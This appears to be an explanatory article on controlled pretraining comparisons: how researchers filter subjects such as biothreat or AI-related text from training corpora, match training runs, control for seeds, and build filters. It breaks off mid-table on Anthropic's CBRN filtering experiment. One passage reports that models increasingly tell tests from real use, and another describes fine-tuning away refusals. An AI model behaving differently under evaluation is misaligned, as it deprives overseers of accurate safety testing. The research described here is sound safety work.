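# Controlled pretraining comparisons between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text

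## What a controlled pretraining comparison is

A controlled pretraining comparison is an experiment that measures what a language model learns from a particular body of text. Researchers train two models in the same way on the same collection of text, except that they remove the text on one subject from one model's training data, and then they test both models. If the model trained without virology papers does worse on virology questions, the missing papers are the most likely cause, because the two models had everything else in common.

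*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) uses the name "controlled pretraining experiment" for any study that trains models from scratch to isolate the effect of one deliberate change. The change may be to the training data, the model's architecture (the arrangement of its internal parts) or the training goal. Filtering studies are controlled pretraining experiments that change the data, mostly by removing text.

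### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and researchers also measure the size of training text in tokens. C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages, contains 156 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Newer corpora contain trillions.

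The model's predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a computer works through the corpus and has the model predict each next token. It then adjusts the weights so that the model would give the actual next token a higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The model also learns facts this way. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that ends by naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model can reliably predict that ending only if its weights somehow encode that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Filtering relies on the fact that if no text in the corpus touches on a subject, directly or indirectly, nothing in the training pushes the weights towards knowledge of it.

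Researchers call the size of the prediction error the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and for a text of T tokens it is the average:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. The loss is 2.30 at a probability of one tenth and zero at certainty. A low loss on the training text could come from memorising it, so researchers compute the loss on text they have set aside, called the held-out loss. Lower is better. Held-out loss suits comparisons well because it needs no exam questions. Anyone with unseen virology papers and unseen cookery columns can measure a model on each. But both models must split text into tokens in the same way, because an average per token changes when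 the tokens do. Jurafsky and Martin give this warning about perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale.

Developers often end pretraining with midtraining, a short stage on selected, higher-quality text, which some papers call annealing. The term has no settled meaning. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) use a working definition of a middle phase, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised text with general text. *ReMiT* (2026) also identifies the stage by a rapid fall in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. This short stage matters to a filtering study because the selected text is often rich in science, so a filter applied only to the web pages could leave in place the densest source of the material it was meant to remove.

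Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like a chatbot. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with examples of instructions and good answers, then usually by rewarding the answers people prefer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of text. Developers use it in post-training, but anyone with a copy of the weights can use it too. Filtering studies therefore use it mainly as an attack, to test whether someone can restore the missing knowledge and how much text that takes.

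### Two runs, one difference

In a controlled pretraining comparison, researchers choose a target domain, the subject they want to remove from the training text, and build a filter that flags documents about it. They train one model on the original corpus (the unfiltered model) and another on the corpus without the flagged documents (the filtered model). Both models have the same architecture, number of weights and training settings, and train on the same amount of text. The retained domain is everything the filtered model is still supposed to know.

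A baker who wants to know what salt does for bread can bake two loaves with the same flour in the same oven, leaving the salt out of one. She would learn much less by comparing her salted loaf with a saltless one from another bakery, because that bakery also used different flour and a different oven.

The unfiltered model stands in for what the filtered model would have been like if the text had stayed in, which nobody can observe directly. In its summary of one such experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI writes that its runs were identical apart from the data, and that this "allows us to make causal claims" about filtering.

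A gap between the filtered and unfiltered models measures the effect of the text that the filter removed. That text is never exactly the target domain, because every filter misses some documents that belong to it and removes some that don't. Researchers must also either train the filtered model on less text or replace what was removed, and both options introduce a second, small difference between the models. Training starts from random numbers, so even two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results, and a gap means little until it is clearly larger than that variation. The timing of the test matters too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares architectures rather than corpora, tests its models before any post-training because a difference could otherwise come from that later stage, and the same reasoning applies when comparing training data.

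Published models from different developers usually differ in data, size and training recipe all at once, and any of these could produce a gap between them. Comparing one developer's filtered model with another's unfiltered model is therefore a poor test of filtering, though it would be far cheaper than training a new pair. Outsiders often cannot even establish how the data differed. EleutherAI complains that companies that report filtering for safety do not disclose how they filtered or how much they removed.

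Comparing more models helps somewhat. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) looks at existing models to relate their performance to the make-up of their training data and other design decisions. This is a good way to find patterns worth testing, but it cannot rule out that developers who put more code in the mix, say, also did something else that helped. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn about categories of people and things, ran into this limit. The researchers began with open models and saw signs in their behaviour that the training data mattered, but those models had trained on such a mixed set of documents that the signs could have had other explanations. The researchers then trained a small model from scratch on text whose contents they controlled.

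Controlled pretraining comparisons are expensive, so not everyone runs them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A comparison needs at least two pretraining runs, so researchers use much smaller models and hope that the results carry over. As a shortcut, Bordt and Pawelczyk run ten experiments inside a single training run, each altering a different small part of the data, and check whether the experiments interfere with one another. Others start from a partly trained model and change only the text that follows, but this is of little use for studying removal because the model has probably already been trained on the text in question.

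### Why removing knowledge afterwards is different

Machine unlearning, which means training one model on everything and then deleting the unwanted knowledge from it, seems to offer another way to avoid a second training run. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) relates unlearning to filtering much as follows. Let A be the training procedure, S the whole corpus and F the part to forget. Ordinary training gives the model A(S), and training from scratch without F gives the filtered model, A(S − F). An unlearning method starts from A(S) and tries to reach something close to A(S − F) without retraining from scratch. *The Unseen Threat* therefore treats retraining from scratch as exact unlearning, and the methods that need less compute as attempts to approximate it.

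Unlearning methods are meant to produce a model like the filtered one, but it is hard to check whether they have. The weights of A(S) already encode the subject, mixed with everything else the model learned. An unlearning method may erase that knowledge or only suppress it, and *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) points out that tests of the model's outputs alone cannot distinguish the two. Further training reveals the difference. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) takes up an earlier account on which fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so that a little more fine-tuning can restore them. Training a model to refuse certain questions is shallower still, since the model may still be able to answer them.

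An experiment on an unlearned model mainly tests the unlearning method. Finding out what the text taught requires a model that never trained on it. Unlearning can still be useful, and it takes much less compute than pretraining another model.

### Why researchers run these comparisons

Much of the work on dangerous knowledge starts from a worry about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen what users ask, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how these protections are lost after a public release. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model and fine-tune away its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor them or recall the copies. Safety then depends on what is in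 the weights themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that safeguards applied before training are "uniquely durable", because a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

That is true, but the user can still teach the model the subject from scratch or paste a textbook into the prompt. EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes the model more resistant to the first approach. It does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and it hopes that good data will be hard for most attackers to get. The Deep Ignorance experiments on biothreat text were designed to measure how much filtering hinders attackers.

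Other researchers care more about how a model behaves than about what it knows. Casper and colleagues expect pretraining data to shape a model's propensities, or tendencies to act in certain ways, as well as its knowledge. On that view, removing toxic text might make a model politer, and the AI-text experiments test whether writing about AI systems affects how a model acts when it plays an AI assistant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against propensities, because a fact about a particular virus may appear in only a handful of documents, while rudeness needs no special knowledge and a model can pick it up almost anywhere.

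A third aim is to build models with little knowledge of people, or of themselves. A model with a poor grasp of what people believe and want should be worse at manipulating them, a misuse that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as documented though not yet widespread. A model with little knowledge of AI systems, and of how developers train and test them, should be less able to tell a test from real use. The same report records that models now do this more often, which creates a risk that testing will miss a dangerous ability. This aim is very demanding of the filter. Virology makes up a small part of the text on the web, whereas people appear in nearly all of it, and no list of forbidden words will remove them from a novel or a court judgment. Text about AI falls between the two, because AI is a recognisable subject but also comes up in news, fiction, software manuals and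 casual conversation.

### The three questions

Whatever the motive, a comparison can answer three questions: what the filtered model lost, what survived the filtering, and what else the filtering damaged.

The loss is the gap between the two models on the target domain. Even when the loss is large, the filtered model can still have considerable ability in that domain. For example, on a test with four options per question, the unfiltered model might get 60 per cent right and the filtered model 40, a loss of 20 points. Blind guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filtered model is still 15 points above chance. Those points may come from documents that the filter missed, from test-taking tricks, or from permitted text that the model pieced together to learn more than anyone intended. Casper and colleagues list this last possibility, that unsafe abilities can emerge from data a filter has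 rightly passed as harmless, among the open problems.

To measure the damage, researchers compare the two models on the retained domain. They look most closely at subjects near the target, such as ordinary biology when the target is biothreats, because a filter is most likely to have removed harmless text there. This question is also the hardest to settle, because the retained domain is everything outside the target and researchers find damage only where they think to test for it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own filters removed enough text that the effects might reach beyond what standard tests cover.

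## Matching the filtered and unfiltered training runs

The filtered and unfiltered models should have the same training except for the removed text. Much of the training setup is easy to match, but the amount of text is not, because filtering out a subject also makes the corpus smaller.

### Settings, data order and later stages

Architecture is the easiest part to match. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) gave every model 6.9 billion weights in 32 layers and used the same hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. These include the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its weights. Each batch held about 4.2 million tokens, so training on 500 billion tokens took 119,209 adjustments. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) later removed text about AI systems from a corpus of the same size and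 used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as its baseline. This saved a pretraining run but meant using the same architecture and web data as that model.

Identical hyperparameters look obviously fair, yet they can decide the result, as Wang, Wu and colleagues found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025). They trained a model of 125 million weights on the web corpus DCLM and on a version of DCLM with more of the duplicates stripped out. At one learning rate the original corpus gave the better model, and at a slightly higher one the stripped version did. Their explanation looks at what a single adjustment does to the held-out loss:

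change in held-out loss ≈ −η (g_held-out · g_train) + ½ η² (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here η is the learning rate, each g is the gradient on the named text (the slope of the loss as the weights change), and H describes the curvature of the held-out loss. At a low learning rate the first term dominates, and the better corpus is the one that moves the weights in the direction the held-out text would. The second term grows with the square of η, so the ranking of two corpora can reverse as the learning rate rises.

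Using the same training settings for both runs suits a study of what a model learns from a body of text under one particular recipe. But a developer who adopted the filter would retune for the filtered corpus and might recover some of the lost performance. Removing a few per cent of the text probably changes the best learning rate very little, while removing half could change it a good deal.

Data order is hard to hold fixed. Training software packs documents end to end into sequences of equal length, so deleting one document shifts everything after it. Reshuffling changes even more. The software that O'Brien and colleagues used shuffles documents before packing them, so a new order produces sequences that never occurred in the other run (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). Tice and colleagues name reshuffling as a possible reason for small increases and decreases in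 the general abilities of some of their models.

Loss masking lets the filtered and unfiltered models read the same sequences in the same order. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) left medical text in the training data but excluded the model's predictions of flagged tokens from the loss. The model still sees the flagged words while it predicts the permitted words around them, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that it may learn something about the flagged words that way. They also tried replacing each flagged token with a blank marker, which hides the words but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

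Later training stages need to match too. Tice and colleagues filtered both the web text and the 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, then gave all their models the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Even identical post-training can shrink the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, or teach the missing subject if the conversations touch on it. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction training and tested base models.

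### Filling the hole

Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3 per cent of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 46.5 billion tokens, leaving 453.5 billion. The unfiltered model trains on the whole corpus, so a filtered model can match it on total tokens or on permitted tokens, but not on both. The table gives the options in billions of tokens.

| Training run | Total tokens | Permitted tokens, counting repeats | Different permitted tokens |
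|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500 | 453.5 | 453.5 |
| Filtered, stops early | 453.5 | 453.5 | 453.5 |
| Filtered, repeats retained text | 500 | 500 | 453.5 |
| Filtered, draws new text | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Stopping early means about 11,000 fewer weight updates at the batch size above. A shorter run leaves a model slightly worse at everything, so some of the drop in performance on the target domain, and some of the apparent damage elsewhere, would come from the missing training. The two runs would also differ in learning rate, which developers usually lower along a curve that reaches its minimum at the last step. A run that stops early must either follow a shorter curve or end before reaching that minimum.

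Tice and colleagues replaced the missing 46.5 billion tokens by repeating documents drawn at random, with replacement, from the retained text. On average, about one retained document in ten then appears at least twice, and one in two hundred at least three times. The filtered model therefore trains on 10 per cent more retained text than the unfiltered model does. The extra training can hide damage to the retained domain. It may also narrow the gap on the target domain, because the repeated text includes neighbouring subjects from which a model can infer part of what is missing.

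Replacing the removed documents with new text gives the filtered model as much training as the unfiltered model, but it also exposes the filtered model to information that the unfiltered model never read. This option needs a pool of text larger than the training budget, which is why Anthropic's researchers started with one in their filtering experiments. If the filter removes science papers and ordinary web pages replace them, the filtered model sees less science of every kind. O'Brien and colleagues guarded against this in part of their midtraining data by using scientific documents that had passed their filter as replacements.

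The best choice depends on the claim. Refilling favours the filtered model on the retained domain, so it could bias a finding that filtering did no damage. Stopping early is the bigger concern when a researcher reports a large loss on the target domain. With 9 per cent of the corpus removed, either bias is probably small.

### What happens when the text runs short

Repetition matters much more when a filter removes most of the corpus. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied this situation with quality filters, which developers use to throw out junk rather than a subject. They asked how good a model a dataset could produce if computing were no object:

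L*(D) = the minimum, over M and N, of loss(A(D, M, N))

A is the training procedure, D is the dataset, M is the number of weights, and N is the number of training steps. In practice, M and N were increased until the loss levelled off or the available compute ran out.

They started with a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They could not train on all of it, so they filtered random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. This keeps the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered corpora the same as they would be at full scale. On the smallest sample, they compared five filters. A check for common English words kept 50.4 per cent of the tokens, a check for repetitive text kept 45.3 per cent, and an English-language filter kept 28.2 per cent. RefinedWeb, which combines several such rules, kept 13 per cent. DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication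 and a quality classifier, kept 2.1 per cent.

With little compute, the unfiltered sample produced worse models than any of its five filtered versions. It produced the best models, measured by average loss on three held-out collections of text, once they had at least 330 million weights and trained for long enough. It never did so for small models, and at 15 million weights it showed no sign of ever catching up with four of the five filtered versions.

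The unfiltered sample still gave better results when Mohri and colleagues reran that comparison with 100 million tokens from DCLM-Baseline. This addresses the objection that the original 14 million tokens, 2.1 per cent of 670 million, were too few to train on. They also tried adding documents whose words they had put in random order. Models with 330 million weights did better with these extra documents, except when the largest amount was added, in which case the model had not yet caught up when training ended. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

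These results do not mean that developers will soon drop their quality filters. A model with a billion weights needed roughly one pass over the unfiltered text to beat RefinedWeb when the sample held 670 million tokens, three passes when it held 2 billion, and ten when it held 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ floating-point operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. This is a long extrapolation, because the full archive is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. They did not test how post-training affects the result, and they expect text that states falsehoods, unlike junk text, to do lasting harm.

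The same scarcity of text can lower a model's general quality when the filter targets a subject, though the loss is then a side effect and not what the comparison tests. If a filter removes a share r of the corpus and the filtered model repeats what is left, it makes 1/(1 − r) passes over the retained text. That is 1.1 passes for Tice and colleagues' filter, two for a filter that removes half the corpus, four for one that removes three quarters, and ten for one that removes nine tenths. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns from repetition after about four passes, so repetition is unlikely to explain much of what Tice and colleagues found. A filter meant to remove every mention of people might well require more than four passes, and the filtered model could then do badly on all subjects because it had run out of fresh text.

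### Control runs

In a random-removal control, researchers delete documents at random until they have removed as many tokens as the filter did, then repeat some of the remaining text to restore the original total, as they did for the filtered model. In the 500-billion-token example, the control would have 453.5 billion different tokens and make 1.1 passes over them, like the filtered model, but it would keep about 42 of the 46.5 billion flagged tokens. Because both models lose the same amount of text, any difference between them comes from which text was removed.

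In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) ran a control of this sort on small models that learn chess from game records. They switched off the training signal for 90 per cent of the moves that players made while in check, a situation that arises on about 7 per cent of boards. These models had to become better at the rest of the game, by 0.40 in loss, before they escaped from check as reliably as a model with the full signal. Switching off the signal for randomly chosen moves at the same density caused no delay.

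Removing random pages does not control for writing style, because a virology paper is longer, more technical and more carefully edited than a typical web page. A model trained without virology papers may do worse on virology questions partly because it saw less scientific prose. Researchers can check by training another model without an unrelated subject written in a similar style, such as astronomy. If the model trained without astronomy answers virology questions as well as the unfiltered model does, the loss is specific to virology. Each filtered model can also serve as the control for the other.

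Most of the large studies lack a random-removal control. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released do not include one, nor do the four main conditions of *Alignment Pretraining*. This matters little when the loss on the target domain is large, because removing a random tenth of the web is unlikely to make a model forget virology. It matters more for small changes on the retained domain, which the refill alone could easily produce.

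### Variation between random seeds

Small differences between the filtered and unfiltered runs could also come from the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In pretraining, the seed determines the initial weights and how the text is shuffled.

Runs that differ only in their seed end up with almost the same loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together, so matching the data order removes little of the noise unless the initial weights match too. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds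 signs that order may matter somewhat more than initial weights, but only in how different kinds of text contribute during training.

Benchmark scores vary more between runs. *Physics of Language Models* reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly from seed to seed, even with the data order fixed. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points on most tests.

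If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. Comparing averages of three runs each lowers that threshold to about 3.2 points. In Deep Ignorance, by O'Brien and colleagues, the unfiltered model scored 47.1 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, while four models with differently filtered data scored between 47.3 and 54.1. A biology filter is unlikely to improve this skill by seven points. The cause might be the text that replaced the filtered documents or the random seed, but one run per model isn't enough to tell.

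Training runs sometimes go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten models at the largest size fell well outside the usual range, and both had shown sudden spikes in their loss during training. Even a team with a single run can check for such spikes. The same study found that models with similar scores often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement only about halfway between chance and perfect. The particular questions that a filtered model gets wrong are therefore weak evidence of what the filter removed.

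### What repeated runs cost

Most large comparisons have one run per condition because training is expensive. Tice and colleagues put each of their 6.9-billion-parameter runs at about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips, and did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

At 20,000 H100 hours per run, training one filtered and one unfiltered model takes 40,000 hours. Using three seeds per condition raises the total to 120,000 hours, or 39 days on 128 chips. Adding a random-removal control and an unrelated-topic control, also with three seeds each, doubles the total to 240,000 hours. The same compute could train twelve different models once each, which helps explain why researchers prefer to test more filters rather than repeat runs.

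Tice and colleagues say they could not afford to train with several seeds. The error bars on their main results show how much the answers changed across eight wordings of the prompt, so they do not show how a second training run would have turned out. They also cite evidence that training is stable across seeds, including work by van der Wal and colleagues, whose largest models were about a seventeenth the size of those Tice and colleagues trained.

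Several papers estimate the noise with less compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much scores vary between the last few saved versions of a single run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trains a 1.6-billion-weight model nine tenths of the way, then finishes it three times on different text. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 per cent over ten tests, although scores on individual tests differed by more than a point. Both methods probably understate the variation, because the versions they compare share their initial weights and most of their training.

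Another way to limit the number of training runs is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests a warm-up on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, uses single runs except at one 3-billion-weight setting, where it uses three seeds and takes the difference between the two models within each seed. The gains and losses on general tasks were consistent in direction across all three pairs. On a grammar test, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single pair could have shown either a gain or a loss. A filtering study could likewise use several seeds for its main filter and one run for each variant.

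### Learning from smaller models

Small models make repeated runs practical, provided that their results carry over to large ones. *DataDecide* is the most thorough test of whether they do. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. For all but the largest size, they stopped the second and third seeds after a quarter of the training. The project took about 820,000 H100 hours. Some of the corpora were versions of one collection with its code or Reddit posts removed, so comparing them is similar to a filtering experiment.

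They then took every pair of corpora and checked whether the one that gave better results with a small model also did so at a billion weights, averaged over three seeds. Results at 150 million weights predicted the better corpus in about 80 per cent of the 300 pairs, where guessing would give 50. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computing. Reliability depended heavily on the test, because a test is useful only if scores differ more between corpora than between seeds. Scoring small models on the probability they gave to the right answer, instead of on how many questions they got right, often helped.

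These results are more encouraging for choosing between corpora than for measuring a filter's effect. Magnusson and colleagues predicted which corpus would perform better, whereas a filtering study needs the size of the difference. Removing a few per cent of a corpus's text is also likely to make less difference than they found between most of their pairs. Wang and colleagues report that small models trained at an ordinary learning rate often rank corpora differently from billion-weight models tuned separately for each corpus. When they trained the small models at a very low learning rate, the two rankings of 23 corpora had a rank correlation above 0.95.

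That remedy preserves the ranking on overall loss, but a small model may know too little about the target domain for filtering to have anything to remove. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models, even those trained on unfiltered text, did too badly on medical exam questions to show whether filtering had worked. They therefore used the exams only for models with 1.8 billion parameters and compared the smaller ones on held-out loss.

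## Building the filter that separates the two corpora

Even perfectly matched runs reveal little about a subject if the filter removed the wrong documents. Researchers can't read 400 million web pages themselves, so they turn the target domain into a rule that a computer can apply to each page. They define the domain, label some example documents, choose a detector that scores every document, and remove those that score above a threshold.

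### From a subject to a rule

Text near the edge of a definition is hard to classify. A manual on growing anthrax for use as a weapon clearly belongs to the subject of biological weapons. A paper on why some strains of influenza spread faster than others could help an attacker, but vaccine developers need it too. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) divided such knowledge into three levels of hazard. They wanted models to keep the lowest level, general biology. The middle level is specialist knowledge such as expert-level virology, which they tested with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They left the most dangerous details out of their work altogether. They expect a model without the specialist knowledge to lack much of the dangerous knowledge that builds on it.

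A filter's definition of harmful text can also depend on the writer's purpose. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sort web pages into safe, topical and toxic. They would keep a news report about an extremist group, which is topical, while a page that promotes the group's hatred is toxic. This distinction makes sense for a filter meant to change how a model behaves, but it suits dangerous knowledge less well, because a model learns the same steps from a laboratory protocol whatever its author intended.

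Even a careful definition of what to filter is a proxy. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove the text that makes a model better at medicine, but they trained their classifier to recognise text about medicine. Such a filter will miss some influential text that is not obviously medical, and it will remove some text that would have taught the model very little.

Researchers next collect labelled examples to train the detector, test it, or both. Experts give the best labels but work slowly. Two specialists at Microsoft labelled 491 web pages for Mendu and colleagues, and their agreement score was 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Harmful pages are rare, so the team first had OpenAI's GPT-4o search a million random pages for anything remotely related to the harms, then chose the harmful examples from the roughly 50,000 it flagged. A harmful page that GPT-4o missed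 had little chance of entering the test, so recall measured on these pages is probably too high.

Language models can label far more documents than experts can, but a classifier trained on poor labels can learn their errors. Rathi and Radford trained a large document classifier on labels from a small, weak one, and the large classifier did consistently worse than the small one.

Researchers judge a detector by its recall, the share of target documents that it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged documents that really are on target. A common summary is the F1 score, which is high only when both are:

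F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, sometimes sharply. The company Essential AI measured this for a simple maths detector while building the web corpus *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). At a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 74.6 per cent of pages from known maths sites and flagged 3.8 per cent of the web crawl. At 0.1, it caught 98.5 per cent and flagged 47.9 per cent. Essential AI wanted to collect maths, but anyone using this detector to remove it would have to delete nearly half the crawl to catch almost all the pages from those sites instead of about three-quarters.

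The right threshold depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how a body of text affects a model can accept losing many harmless documents. For this reason, Tice and colleagues prioritized recall in their keyword filter for AI text, which they call unsuitable for production training. A developer who plans to release the filtered model has more reason to protect precision.

### Four kinds of detector

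Keyword lists need the least compute, since matching strings doesn't require a language model. O'Brien and colleagues flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 biological terms, and caught 98 per cent of the target documents in their test set. Precision was 58 per cent on a test set made mostly of scientific papers and fell to 44 per cent when they added ordinary web documents. Precision was low because terms on the list, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", also appear in documents outside the target subject. Keyword matching ignores how a page uses a term, so in some of their filters O'Brien and colleagues passed the flagged documents to a small trained classifier. Lists also miss text that discusses the subject in everyday words or in a language the list does not cover.

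Small classifiers learn from labelled examples which features of a text indicate the subject. The simplest, such as fastText, use words and short word sequences and ignore how the passage fits together. Essential AI's fastText detector for programming pages caught only 25.2 per cent of pages from known coding sites while flagging 6.4 per cent of the crawl. A large language model that labelled pages by subject caught 96.5 per cent and flagged 7.5 per cent. Essential AI describes its fastText detectors as simple baselines, so a better-trained one would probably narrow the gap. Classifiers built on a small language model use context and do much better. Rathi and Radford's document classifier, built on a model of 224 million weights, reached an F1 of 0.94 on web documents.

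Filter scores need careful interpretation because the reference labels often come from another model. Mendu and colleagues trained a 149-million-parameter classifier on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o, and it reached an F1 of 0.85. That figure measures agreement with GPT-4o, whose own F1 against human experts was 0.83.

Researchers can filter with a large language model without training it, by giving it the definition and asking whether each document fits. In principle this method handles context best, but the results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. Mendu and colleagues refined their prompt on GPT-4o. With the same prompt, F1 on the expert-labelled pages fell to 0.64 for Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which caught only 3 per cent of the toxic pages. Even GPT-4o struggled with pages that report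 a hateful statement without endorsing it.

The other drawback of prompting is the amount of compute it takes. Essential AI's prompted model, with 32 billion weights, labelled 1.4 documents a second on each chip. A model with half a billion weights, trained to imitate its labels, labelled 70. The small model took about 90,000 chip-hours to label 23.6 billion documents, and the large one would have needed roughly 4.7 million. At these speeds, prompting the large model on the 410 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for the main stage of pretraining would take about 81,000 chip-hours, five times as many as training their model took. The small one would take about 1,600. These comparisons are rough because the two teams used different chips. Filtering also takes a smaller share of the total compute as models grow, since a larger model needs more compute to train on each document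 but labelling that document takes the same amount.

Loss-based scoring uses the predictions of two language models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried it at the AI company Anthropic. They specialised one copy of a model in harmful text, called it the canary, and checked whether it predicted a document much better than the ordinary base model did:

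score = loss of the base model on the document − loss of the canary on the document

The idea of loss-based scoring comes from *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), which uses the difference between two losses to choose the most useful training examples. Loss-based scoring needs harmful examples but no harmless ones. However, it requires a specialised model, the canary, and an extra pass over the whole corpus, two overheads that *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists for the original method. It is also likely to give high scores to harmless text that resembles the canary's training examples. For example, a canary trained on weapons chemistry probably also gets better at predicting harmless chemistry.

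### What the errors do to a million documents

Suppose that a corpus has one million documents, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, are target documents. A filter with 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-positive rate removes 9,500 of these and leaves 500. It also removes 2 per cent of the 990,000 harmless documents, or 19,800. About two thirds of the documents it removes are therefore harmless, because the corpus has 99 harmless documents for every target document.

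The retained corpus has 970,700 documents, and the 500 that slipped through make up 0.052 per cent of it. The density of target text has fallen from 1 per cent to about a twentieth of that, so the residual share is 5.2 per cent. With p for the share of documents on target, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formulas are:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

residual share = (1 − r) / (1 − pr − (1 − p)f)

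The table compares this filter with a more cautious and a more aggressive one.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Target documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 990 | 89% | 20% |
| 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% | 5.2% |
| 99% | 10% | 100 | 99,000 | 9% | 1.1% |

Going from the middle filter to the aggressive one removes 400 more target documents and 79,200 more harmless ones, or 198 harmless documents for each extra target document.

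The harmless documents that the filter removes also come mostly from neighbouring subjects. If the corpus had 50,000 documents on ordinary biology and all 19,800 false positives came from them, the filter would delete 40 per cent of ordinary biology but only 2 per cent of harmless text overall.

The same arithmetic means that a filter scores higher on a balanced test set than it will in use. On a test set of half target and half harmless documents, the middle filter would have a precision of 98 per cent and an F1 of 0.96. On the million documents, its F1 is 0.48, only because the share of target documents is smaller.

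Combining two detectors changes both how many target documents the filter misses and how much harmless text it removes. Removing a document if either detector flags it can only raise recall, but usually removes more harmless text. Requiring both to flag it keeps more harmless text but can only lower recall. If the second detector recognised 80 per cent of the 9,500 target documents that the middle filter caught, requiring both flags would remove 7,600 and leave 2,400, nearly five times as many as the first detector would leave on its own.

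### Anthropic's experiment on weapons text

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported trying to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They tested six detection methods, several of which relied on a "constitution", their term for a written statement of which content counts as harmful.

| Method | How it scores a document | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Training on labelled harmful and harmless text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
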